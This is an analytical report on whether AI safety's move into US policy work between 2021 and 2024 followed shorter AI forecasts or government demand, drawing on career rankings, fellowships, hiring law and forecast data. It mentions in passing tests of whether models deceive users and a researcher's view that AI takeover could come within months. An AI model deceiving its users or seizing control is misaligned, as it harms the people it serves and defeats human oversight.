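# Career advice, policy fellowships and job postings as evidence of AI safety's turn to policy

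## The question, the organisations and the two explanations

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its members worry about AI systems that pursue goals against human wishes, and about people who use AI to build weapons or seize power. The field began with the technical problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Between 2021 and 2024, its members put more of their effort into government and policy, much of it in Washington. The change appears in the career rankings of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice; in the US fellowships that place technically trained people in government; and in job postings in AI governance.

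People in AI safety may have turned to policy when they did because they came to expect advanced AI sooner, or because the US government began to want people who understood AI. If changed forecasts were the reason, the turn should last even if Washington loses interest.

### Technical research and governance

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems themselves behave safely. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide for people considering the career, places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on current models, for instance to test whether a model can deceive its users. Theoretical researchers prove theorems about properties a safe future system should have. The organisation estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people did technical work aimed at reducing existential risks from AI.

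AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The *AI governance* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it more narrowly as the "study" of such norms and institutions. That definition suited the early years, when there was little practical work to do. The term now covers practice too, and the part done in or for governments is called AI policy.

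Technical AI governance, the use of technical skill to inform or carry out policy, lies between the two fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) lists three uses: finding out where intervention is needed, judging whether a proposed measure would work, and designing ways to enforce a rule or reward compliance. For example, a rule that limits access to the chips for training large models requires someone who knows how to verify what those chips are doing.

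The line between technical safety work and governance is hard to draw. The 80,000 Hours research guide gives METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as an example of technical safety work. But 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, from August 2024, gives norms for testing dangerous abilities as an example of technical governance. Someone could be counted as moving from safety to governance while running much the same tests, so part of any apparent turn to policy may be relabelling.

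But the turn is more than that. In the same update, the organisation put governance above technical research in its ranking of the careers it thinks do the most good, which is separate from its ranking of world problems. It also reported a large increase in governance jobs and said, without giving a count, that it knew of many people with technical track records who had chosen governance because they thought they could do more there. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* gives a rough count for Washington. It found that one funder was behind the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That is a noticeable number for a field with a few hundred technical researchers, though tiny compared with the federal workforce.

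### Who advises and who pays

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that began in Oxford in 2011, is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It gives free career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people individually, and over 3,000 had said that they changed their career plans as a result. In September 2026 Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) announced an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying. The 80,000 Hours rankings are useful evidence because they are public, but they are not a neutral gauge of opinion in the field, because readers act on them and a change that favours policy also sends people towards it.

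The main funder of AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025). It says its AI safety work began in 2015, and it has directed more than $4 billion of the couple's money across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals.

Coefficient Giving is also the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it incubated the programme that became the Horizon Fellowship, the field's best-known fellowship, which places people in Washington. The ranking and the fellowship are therefore not independent evidence, because a single change of mind at the funder could have affected both. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, disputes that the funder steered the fellowship. In The Chronicle of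 Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he described the relationship as hands-off from the start. But a funder that stays out of daily decisions still chooses what to fund and when.

### How a policy fellowship works

A policy fellowship is a programme that selects people, often trains them, and places them for a fixed term in a government office or think tank (the host office). The programme usually pays their salary. The people selected in one round are a cohort.

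Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for fellows starting work in 2023, describes the steps from application to placement. Applicants sent in a CV, short answers and an essay during 2022. Those bound for think tanks and the executive branch then trained part-time for ten weeks, from January to March 2023, while keeping their jobs or finishing their degrees. The training covered how policy offices work and how to write for them. In March and April they looked for a host office, with introductions and interview practice from the programme, and anyone who found none within two months of training dropped out. Placements began in spring or summer. Those bound for Congress had a faster course, with three weeks of full-time training in Washington and three weeks of matching with offices.

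Most fellows received $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000, plus money for health care. A placement ran for six or twelve months, and a renewal could double its length. All 15 finalists from the previous round had found a host.

That perfect record is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. When someone else pays a fellow's salary, the host provides little more than a desk and some supervision, so it may accept help that it would never have advertised for. A vacancy that the government funds from its own budget is stronger evidence. Zwetsloot concluded after one round that there was "a real demand" among policy organisations, and he may be right, but those organisations paid almost nothing for the fellows.

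### How a nonprofit can pay someone who works in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the main legal route for this in the executive branch. It allows staff to move temporarily between federal agencies and states, universities and certain other organisations. Under the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer research, education, advice or similar services to governments or universities on public management. The agency that wants the person certifies that the nonprofit qualifies, then signs a written agreement with the nonprofit and the person.

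According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), the nonprofit and the agency negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. If it covers none, the nonprofit pays the person's whole salary while they do government work. The person can either stay on the nonprofit's payroll, which is called a "detail", or take a temporary federal appointment. Either way, the assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies.

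The Act suits a professor on leave better than a newcomer. The person must already have held a career position with the sending organisation for at least 90 days, and OPM warns agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers, which is largely what fellowships like Horizon's exist to do. Ben Buchanan, who took leave from Georgetown University to advise the Biden White House on AI, is closer to the typical case. He defended the arrangement in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, pointing out that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts.

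Politico reported that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, but the regulation gives little support for that. Its definition of a federal agency includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but does not mention the offices of members or committees. House offices instead take fellows paid by outside organisations under the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), which allows a private organisation to sponsor a fellow in a mid-career education programme if the arrangement gives no undue advantage to special interests and the member assigns no work that benefits the sponsor. Senate rules require a fellow's supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much. The House had no such rule when POGO, a watchdog group, and others petitioned for one.

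Congress's auditors at the GAO found that OPM lacks complete and accurate data on how often agencies use the Act, so nobody can measure the turn to policy by counting assignments under it each year.

### Two explanations and what each predicts

In this field, a timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AI of a stated, very high capability will arrive, and a forecast update is a dated, published change to that estimate. The timelines explanation is that people moved into policy because they had shortened their timelines and concluded that they had less time to prepare. On this explanation, they would have moved even if no official had asked for them.

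Government demand means requests, hiring authority, vacancies or mandates through which public bodies seek people who know AI. The demand explanation is that people moved into policy because these openings appeared, and would have moved even if their timelines had not changed.

The timelines explanation is incomplete, because a shorter timeline is a reason to hurry but not yet a reason to go into policy. It could just as well send people into technical research, particularly as 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes the path to influence in government as long, with security clearances that can take many months. Someone who expects the decisive systems in three years might reasonably decide that Washington is too slow. The explanation therefore requires a further premise, such as the August 2024 update's claim that decisions about how AI development proceeds may be needed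 to give technical researchers more time. The demand explanation accounts for the move towards policy without a further premise, but it does not explain why a general need for AI expertise should draw in people who worry about catastrophe, rather than anybody who can program.

The order of events is the simplest test of the two explanations. If timelines drove the change, new programmes and rankings should follow forecast updates, even when officials showed no interest. If demand drove it, new programmes and rankings should follow mandates and vacancies.

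Programme size is another way to tell the two explanations apart. If the timelines explanation is right, growth should be concentrated in programmes that AI safety funders pay for, because only particular people believe in short timelines. Older technology fellowships with other backers, such as TechCongress, should hardly change. If the demand explanation is right, all of these programmes should grow, because a Senate office that needs help with an AI bill can get it from any of them. They should also all shrink if the government stops asking for help.

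The two explanations also predict growth in different kinds of programme. If the cause is urgency, quick routes for experienced candidates should grow more than slow ones for students, and technical research training should expand at the same time, since the same urgency applies there. If the cause is demand, placements inside government should grow more than those at think tanks, covering whatever subjects officials care about, and jobs funded by the government itself should appear. Speed alone does not distinguish the two explanations, because policy openings can close quickly, so people responding to them also have to hurry.

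People's stated reasons will not settle which explanation is right. Timelines do play a part in stated strategy. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) lists different expectations about timelines as one reason others might reject its decision to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the organisation's reasons for the 2024 ranking change include both accelerating AI progress and governments more ready to act. A single event can also support both explanations. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* describes interest in regulating AI as growing after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. That release also gave people a reason to revise their forecasts.

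Both explanations may also be wrong, or account for little of the turn to policy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) attributes the field's expansion into technical governance to criticism that its focus on technology left out AI's effects on society. 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of managers makes jobs in technical safety research hard to get, which could push good candidates towards policy whatever they believed about timelines or Washington.

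### Why visible dates mislead

A programme becomes visible some time after somebody decides to create it, and this gap, the lead time, makes dates harder to compare.

Suppose a foundation designs a fellowship in month 0, advertises it in month 3 and places ten people in government offices in month 12. In month 10, Congress holds a big hearing on AI. The hearing cannot have prompted the fellowship, which had already been advertised for seven months, but it looks like the cause to a journalist who counts ten fellows in month 12 and none before. In general, if a change becomes visible at date V and has lead time L, whatever prompted it happened no later than V − L, which here is month 0. A fellowship prompted by the hearing and built at the same pace would place its first people in month 22.

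Real lead times are about this long. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice from late July 2026, describes a round in which fellows look for host offices in April and May 2027 and typically start that summer, about a year after the advertisement. Such a delay can easily mislead, as the Open Philanthropy round for 2023 shows. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, that already described the candidates the fellowship would consider. The programme was therefore older than ChatGPT, which came out that November, but fellows from that round who reached Washington in mid-2023 arrived at the height of the excitement over chatbots.

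A website ranking has a much shorter lead time, since its authors can change it in an afternoon once they agree. Forecasts also lag, because people often change their minds well before they publish.

The rule also has an exception, because people can act on demand that they expect. A funder who thinks Congress will take up AI next year may start training advisers now, so the programme comes before the event that explains it. Demand can also exist earlier without leaving a public trace. Zwetsloot traces his fellowship to 2019, when he was recruiting for a Georgetown think tank and found that people who knew the technology but had no policy experience were too risky to hire. The first class of fellows came in 2022.

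The start of a programme and its later growth therefore need separate dates, and perhaps separate causes. Suppose the invented foundation advertises another round in month 15 and places thirty people in month 24. The hearing in month 10 still cannot explain why the fellowship exists. It may well explain why the cohort tripled, because the foundation could choose the new number at any time up to month 15, and enlarging a programme that already has staff, a curriculum and willing host offices takes less time than creating one.

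## When forecasts of advanced AI moved

Forecasters brought their dates for advanced AI sharply forward in the spring and summer of 2022, and again after ChatGPT came out that November. The earlier move is better evidence for the timelines explanation, because the research results behind it got much less attention outside the field than ChatGPT did.

Forecasts can be old by the time they are published. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019, but the results were published in June 2022. The researchers had put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Readers in 2022 were therefore seeing views from before GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each forecast needs both the date it was made and the date it was published.

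### Open Philanthropy's in-house forecast

Open Philanthropy commissioned the field's best-known forecast and also backed its best-known fellowship. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, drafted a long report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined the term as software that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To make that measurable, she required economic growth to become ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

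Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide to how much computation transformative AI would need. She estimated how much computation a brain performs and used that to set the size of an AI model. She then estimated how much data a model of that size would need, based on how existing models improve with more data, and so how much computation its training would take. Finally, she estimated when a developer could afford that training. The result depended heavily on how long a model must work at a task before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, because training on long tasks takes far more computation.

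*Biological Anchors*, a February 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results of Cotra's draft as a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own overall view was similar, with a median of about 2050 and roughly 15% by 2036. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted the draft in September 2020, with a notice that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

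On 2 August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) passed the news on to other effective altruists the next day in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. The ten-year change in the median understates how much her view had changed, because her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from about 15% to 35%. A policy fellowship trains people who may need a decade to become influential, so its funder should care more about the 2036 probability than the median.

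Cotra said the update catalogued fairly gradual changes in her views over two years and was not prompted by a sharp one. She had therefore changed her mind by the time she published it, and colleagues could have heard about this much earlier.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she thought it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Models had also improved faster on some tests than forecasters had predicted. But much of the ten-year shift came from rethinking the threshold, which she could have done without any new developments in AI.

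### The surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. It defines this as the point when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody has put them to use. Respondents also assume that no major disruption holds science back.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), published the next day, reported a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys.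 The 2016 survey had given a date of 2061, and AI Impacts later recalculated the 2022 date as 2060, so the researchers' combined forecast had moved only one year earlier.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,778 responses between 11 and 24 October 2023. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence, based on 1,714 of them, gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before. The new survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but that probably does not explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

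The dates deserve little trust because they depended heavily on how the question was asked. The team asked half the respondents for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and the other half for the probability by given years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. When the team asked other respondents about the automation of every occupation, which ought to mean nearly the same thing as the automation of every task, the 50% date was 2116. The evidence that forecasts moved earlier is much firmer. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, and the 50% date for automating every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116.

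The 2023 results became public in January 2024, so they cannot have prompted anything in 2023, but they show that opinion among researchers moved between August 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and its more capable successor GPT-4 both came out in that interval and are the obvious cause, though the change cannot be dated more precisely from the surveys.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. It combines the forecasts into a community estimate and scores people on their accuracy, which encourages them to update when there is news. Metaculus is the best record of when opinion moved because the estimate is always public, with no delay between collecting forecasts and publishing them.

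The site has two long-running questions about general AI. The weaker one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can, among other things, solve SAT maths problems from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger one, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Its system must also be able to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, and to assemble a car from instructions.

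*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the key forecast values for 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, compares the estimates at that time with those of a year earlier.

| When the community held this view | Weaker question | Stronger question | Source |
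|---|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | October 2033 | Anthony; Barnett |

Most of the change came before ChatGPT's release. The forecast for the weaker question moved about fourteen years in the seven months before 31 October 2022 and about two years in the five months after. Over the same two periods, the forecast for the stronger question moved about seventeen years and then about eight.

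Much of the first drop happened within weeks. In April 2022 Google announced the language model PaLM, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. By 19 April the weaker estimate was 2033, according to the New Savanna blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). The post's title was later changed to include "2029!!" In May DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm.

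There are reasons to discount this drop. The forecast for the weaker question had been 2032 in late 2020 before it rose to 2047 in October 2021, so the drop in spring 2022 began by reversing a recent rise. The number of forecasters also grew from 284 to 354 in a month, and newcomers with short timelines can lower the estimate without anyone changing their mind. The wording of the question mattered too. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, and moved from 2034 to 2026 after Gato did so. That is a reasonable response to the question, but it has little to do with how soon AI could replace human workers.

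Even so, people who followed AI closely had come to expect advanced AI sooner. The forecast for the stronger question moved earlier by even more years, and that question required much more than Gato could do. Cotra, using a different method, also moved her forecast earlier that summer.

Opinion had not changed among forecasters in general. During 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions, and 89 experts on various global risks. One question asked about an AI system whose requirements fell between those of the two Metaculus questions. By the end of October the superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the median for the nine AI specialists who answered was 2046. The superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare AGI achieved by 2030 at 1%. Hadshar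 also records that in January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of its own version of AGI by 2030 at 31%. A well-informed person could therefore have ended 2022 with short or long timelines, depending on which forecasters they trusted.

### Whose forecasts could have moved careers

Funders and career advisers can change people's careers in a way that a survey median cannot. Of all the forecasts published from 2020 to 2022, Cotra's had the most direct link to fellowship funding. Astral Codex Ten wrote that Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion, probably the majority of the money in the field, and that her report was likely to affect millions of dollars of funding. Some teams in the 2022 tournament also cited her report when they argued for shorter timelines, along with forecasts by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders.

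That path still depended on other people's decisions. Open Philanthropy explicitly declined to adopt the 2020 report as its own view, and one researcher's median is a poor guide to what a whole foundation believes. The foundation was also already trying to reduce the risks from AI, which is why it wanted the forecast.

The clearest dated forecast from 80,000 Hours came in March 2025, when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. It appeared the same spring as the organisation's decision to concentrate on AGI, but seven months after the August 2024 update that ranked governance above technical research. The article therefore cannot explain that ranking, though Todd and his colleagues may have held similar views for some time before he published them.

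The Metaculus estimates probably mattered most to people who might change jobs. They were free to read, and followers quickly passed on the big moves. In a post from 24 March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong wondered whether the new figures were the "fire alarm" for general AI that some had said would never come. But when the estimate for weak AGI fell in April 2022, one commentator took it as a reason to speed up work on alignment, which usually means technical research rather than policy.

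The researcher surveys reached a different audience. AI Impacts lists citations of the 2022 survey in the New York Times, the Economist and Politico, nearly all from 2023. The survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had barely moved since 2016, so a journalist or congressional aide was more likely to notice that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That figure had not changed since 2016 either. If the survey affected the turn to policy, it may have done so by worrying people in Washington, which would support the demand explanation.

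### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, the dates in the older forecasts looked very distant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a follow-up to the Astral Codex Ten essay, credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom but says its date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Most participants in the debate now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Forecasts did not shorten steadily. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In December their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely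 because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the meantime. The estimate for the stronger Metaculus question also moved later, from April 2030 early in 2025 to October 2033 by that October.

Both then reversed. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The "Automated Coder" milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

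Forecasts moved much more in November. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They used the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The Metaculus forecast for the stronger question was 15 April 2030 that month, back where it had been in early 2025.

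*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions a week later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised Cotra on her 2020 report, thought a takeover by AI systems was possible within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, but the recent record of forecasts does not support their view. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low, and so were those in Todd's own article of March 2025.

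### The windows in which forecasts moved most

The first window runs from April 2022, when the forecast on the weaker Metaculus question dropped, to August 2022, when Cotra published her update. The window may have opened earlier for Open Philanthropy, since her views had been shifting since 2020. The foundation's decisions in 2021 could reflect a change of mind that the public learned about only in August 2022, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

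The second window runs from the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 to about April 2023. The stronger Metaculus question is the better guide for this period, because the forecast date on the weaker one had less room to move earlier. AI researchers as a group probably changed their forecasts in this window too, but their new views were not published until January 2024.

The third opened in November 2026. It is too recent to have affected any fellow already at work, because a programme conceived in response and built at the usual pace would place its first fellows around the end of 2027.

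## When the US government began asking for AI expertise

By March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT came out, an official US commission was calling for more people who understood AI. Federal agencies began a coordinated effort to hire them only after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of the activity between those dates reflected politicians' interest in AI rather than demand for experts.

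A salaried vacancy is a firmer commitment to AI expertise than a hearing or a policy fellowship. A senator may hold a hearing on AI without wanting to employ anyone, and fellowships supply advisers to offices that may badly want one but have no money to pay them.

Hearings, bills and laws show government attention to AI, and anyone can count them. Job announcements, hires and budgets show funded vacancies, at least in the executive branch. The evidence that offices want AI expertise is much weaker. It comes mostly from surveys, official estimates of need and statements by people who run fellowships, and those people have a reason to describe the need as large.

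### Demand before ChatGPT

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, and it supported research institutes and education. The Act made AI a permanent concern of government, but most of the work it created was for scientists.

Better evidence of demand came that March, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had set up in 2018, released its 756-page final report. According to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, commissioner Mignon Clyburn said interviews with hundreds of officials had shown that the government did not have enough digital talent.

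NSCAI's chapter on government staff, *Technical Talent in Government*, described an "alarming talent deficit" in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The commission considered this the greatest obstacle to the country being ready for AI by 2025. It attributed the deficit less to pay than to technologists' belief, often correct, that they would struggle to do meaningful work in government with modern tools. Slow hiring and security clearances put them off further.

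NSCAI proposed that departments create corps of digital specialists with their own career rules, as the Army does for its doctors. It also wanted a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year, and a new university, modelled on the military academies, to train civil servants. It recommended temporary hiring through routes such as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone working in an agency. A foundation considering a policy fellowship in 2021 could therefore cite an official body that wanted more technical people in government and supported bringing them in temporarily from outside.

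But the commission mostly wanted software developers, data scientists and AI practitioners, because it thought the side with the best talent would win the competition in AI. It was not looking for people to prevent an AI catastrophe. The House Armed Services Committee and an oversight subcommittee held a joint hearing on the recommendations.

In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Travis Moore estimated that fewer than 20 of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. As a House aide in 2013, he needed someone to explain what it meant to anonymise data before a vote on a cybersecurity bill. He could find nobody on Capitol Hill who could, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. Moore founded TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, so he has a stake in the answer. He also reported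 that 865 technologists had applied to his programmes in a year, which suggests that Congress lacked openings rather than willing people.

Congress had already created a few openings. The defence act for 2020 authorised a Technology and National Security Fellowship, which gives people with science and engineering training one-year posts in the Defense Department or in congressional offices that work on defence. The law treats fellows as federal employees, paid on the government's scale. Moore expected the first full cohort on Capitol Hill in autumn 2021. The fellowship predates the excitement over chatbots by more than a year, but it covered technology in general.

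Three measures in 2022 dealt with AI or its hardware more directly. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed that summer, required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to study a scholarship programme that would train AI professionals for government work. The study had to assess the federal government's current and future demand for them. NSF (2024) delivered it two years later, so a reader could mistake it for a response to ChatGPT, which was released after the law passed.

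On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A rule like this means the government continually needs people skilled in technical AI governance. Ten days later Biden signed the AI Training Act, which required an AI training programme for federal staff who buy and manage technology. The Act is weak evidence that the government wanted new employees, because it was meant to train existing ones.

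By the time ChatGPT came out, the US government had a documented shortage of AI expertise, an official recommendation to recruit from outside, and a new area of policy that depended on technical knowledge. It still had no government-wide drive to hire AI specialists.

### Congress pays attention in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and suggested that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, lists helping to organise the hearing among its fellows' achievements. Technologists already working in Congress therefore helped to produce a hearing that is often treated as the moment Congress began to take AI seriously, and that looks from outside like the start of its demand for technologists.

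Congressional offices seem to have wanted help soon afterwards. On 21 July the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs a long-established science fellowship, emailed an "urgent" call for AI fellows to work in Congress. Ahearn (2023) forwarded it to a mailing list for linguistic anthropologists in *Rapid Response AI Fellows in Congress*. Applications were due by 5 August, about two weeks later. The AAAS probably would not have recruited so quickly unless it expected offices to take the fellows, though the call doesn't show how many offices had asked for one.

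In September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began a series of nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first. The forums did not create any jobs, but they show that Senate leaders took AI seriously, and senators who attended may well have wanted advisers of their own.

There appears to be no public count of the congressional offices that have asked for an AI fellow. The nearest substitute is TechCongress's list of past hosts, which names 42 members' offices and many committees. But that list covers fellows in every area of technology, goes back to before ChatGPT, and leaves out offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one.

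Better records would have been easy to keep. In 2021 Moore had asked Congress for a public register of fellows paid by outside sources, showing who paid each fellow and where they worked. At that time even the Congressional Research Service had only a selected list of programmes, which it updated infrequently. Fellowships must already know how many offices approach them for each fellow they place, and publishing that ratio every year would provide the best available measure of congressional demand. Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute came closest to providing such a measure in November 2023, when he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowship programmes were too small to meet hiring managers' needs. He gave no number, and he added that the government needed permanent, in-house capacity.

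### How the AI talent surge worked

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and gave agencies many other tasks. Agencies needed staff for this work, so the order also launched a "National AI Talent Surge". To run the surge, it set up the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, convened by senior White House offices and including OPM, the federal personnel office. The task force's April 2024 progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, is the main source of figures on the surge.

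The task force opened a single website where applicants could look for federal AI jobs, and it supported career fairs where agencies could interview people and sometimes make tentative offers on the spot. OPM gave agencies direct-hire authority for AI posts in six occupations, including computer scientist, data scientist and programme analyst. This authority lets an agency skip the usual step of rating and ranking applicants, and about 30% of AI job announcements used it. OPM also allowed agencies to make temporary appointments of up to four years for work on the order.

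The government recruited for the surge through three existing federal programmes. The Presidential Innovation Fellows are senior technologists who advise an agency for a year. The US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and then moves them into permanent federal jobs. The US Digital Service, then part of the president's executive office, hired experienced technologists to improve public services. Unlike Horizon fellows, these recruits joined the federal workforce, so each place counts as a funded vacancy.

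| Route into government | Hired for AI roles, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | More than 150 | No figure |

Agencies planned to hire more than 500 additional people by September 2025. The Defense Department had separate targets of more than 2,500 people by the end of the 2024 fiscal year and more than 9,000 by the end of 2025. The progress report gives no figure for how many people the department had hired.

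Applications rose far more than hiring did. In the month after the order, the federal technology programmes received on average 288% more AI applications than in earlier periods. The US Digital Service reported a rise of 2,325%. It counted 507 new applicants with AI skills, so if both figures cover the same people, the rise was from only about 21. The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps together received more than 2,500 applications for AI roles within two weeks, and expected to fill 86 of those roles in 2024.

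Those applications show that technologists wanted to work for the government, but the number of funded places limited the surge. Even the Digital Corps, an established programme, had not hired any AI fellows five months after the order, because its next cohort was due in the summer.

*US Tech Force*, an analysis by the law and AI think tank LawAI, puts the surge's total at around 250 hires from October 2023 to October 2024. That is close to the sum of the hires made by March and those planned for the summer, which suggests that the 500 further hires had hardly begun by the presidential election. Congress's auditors checked 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements and reported in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* that agencies had carried out all of them. But those were tasks such as convening councils and issuing guidance, which an agency can complete without hiring anyone.

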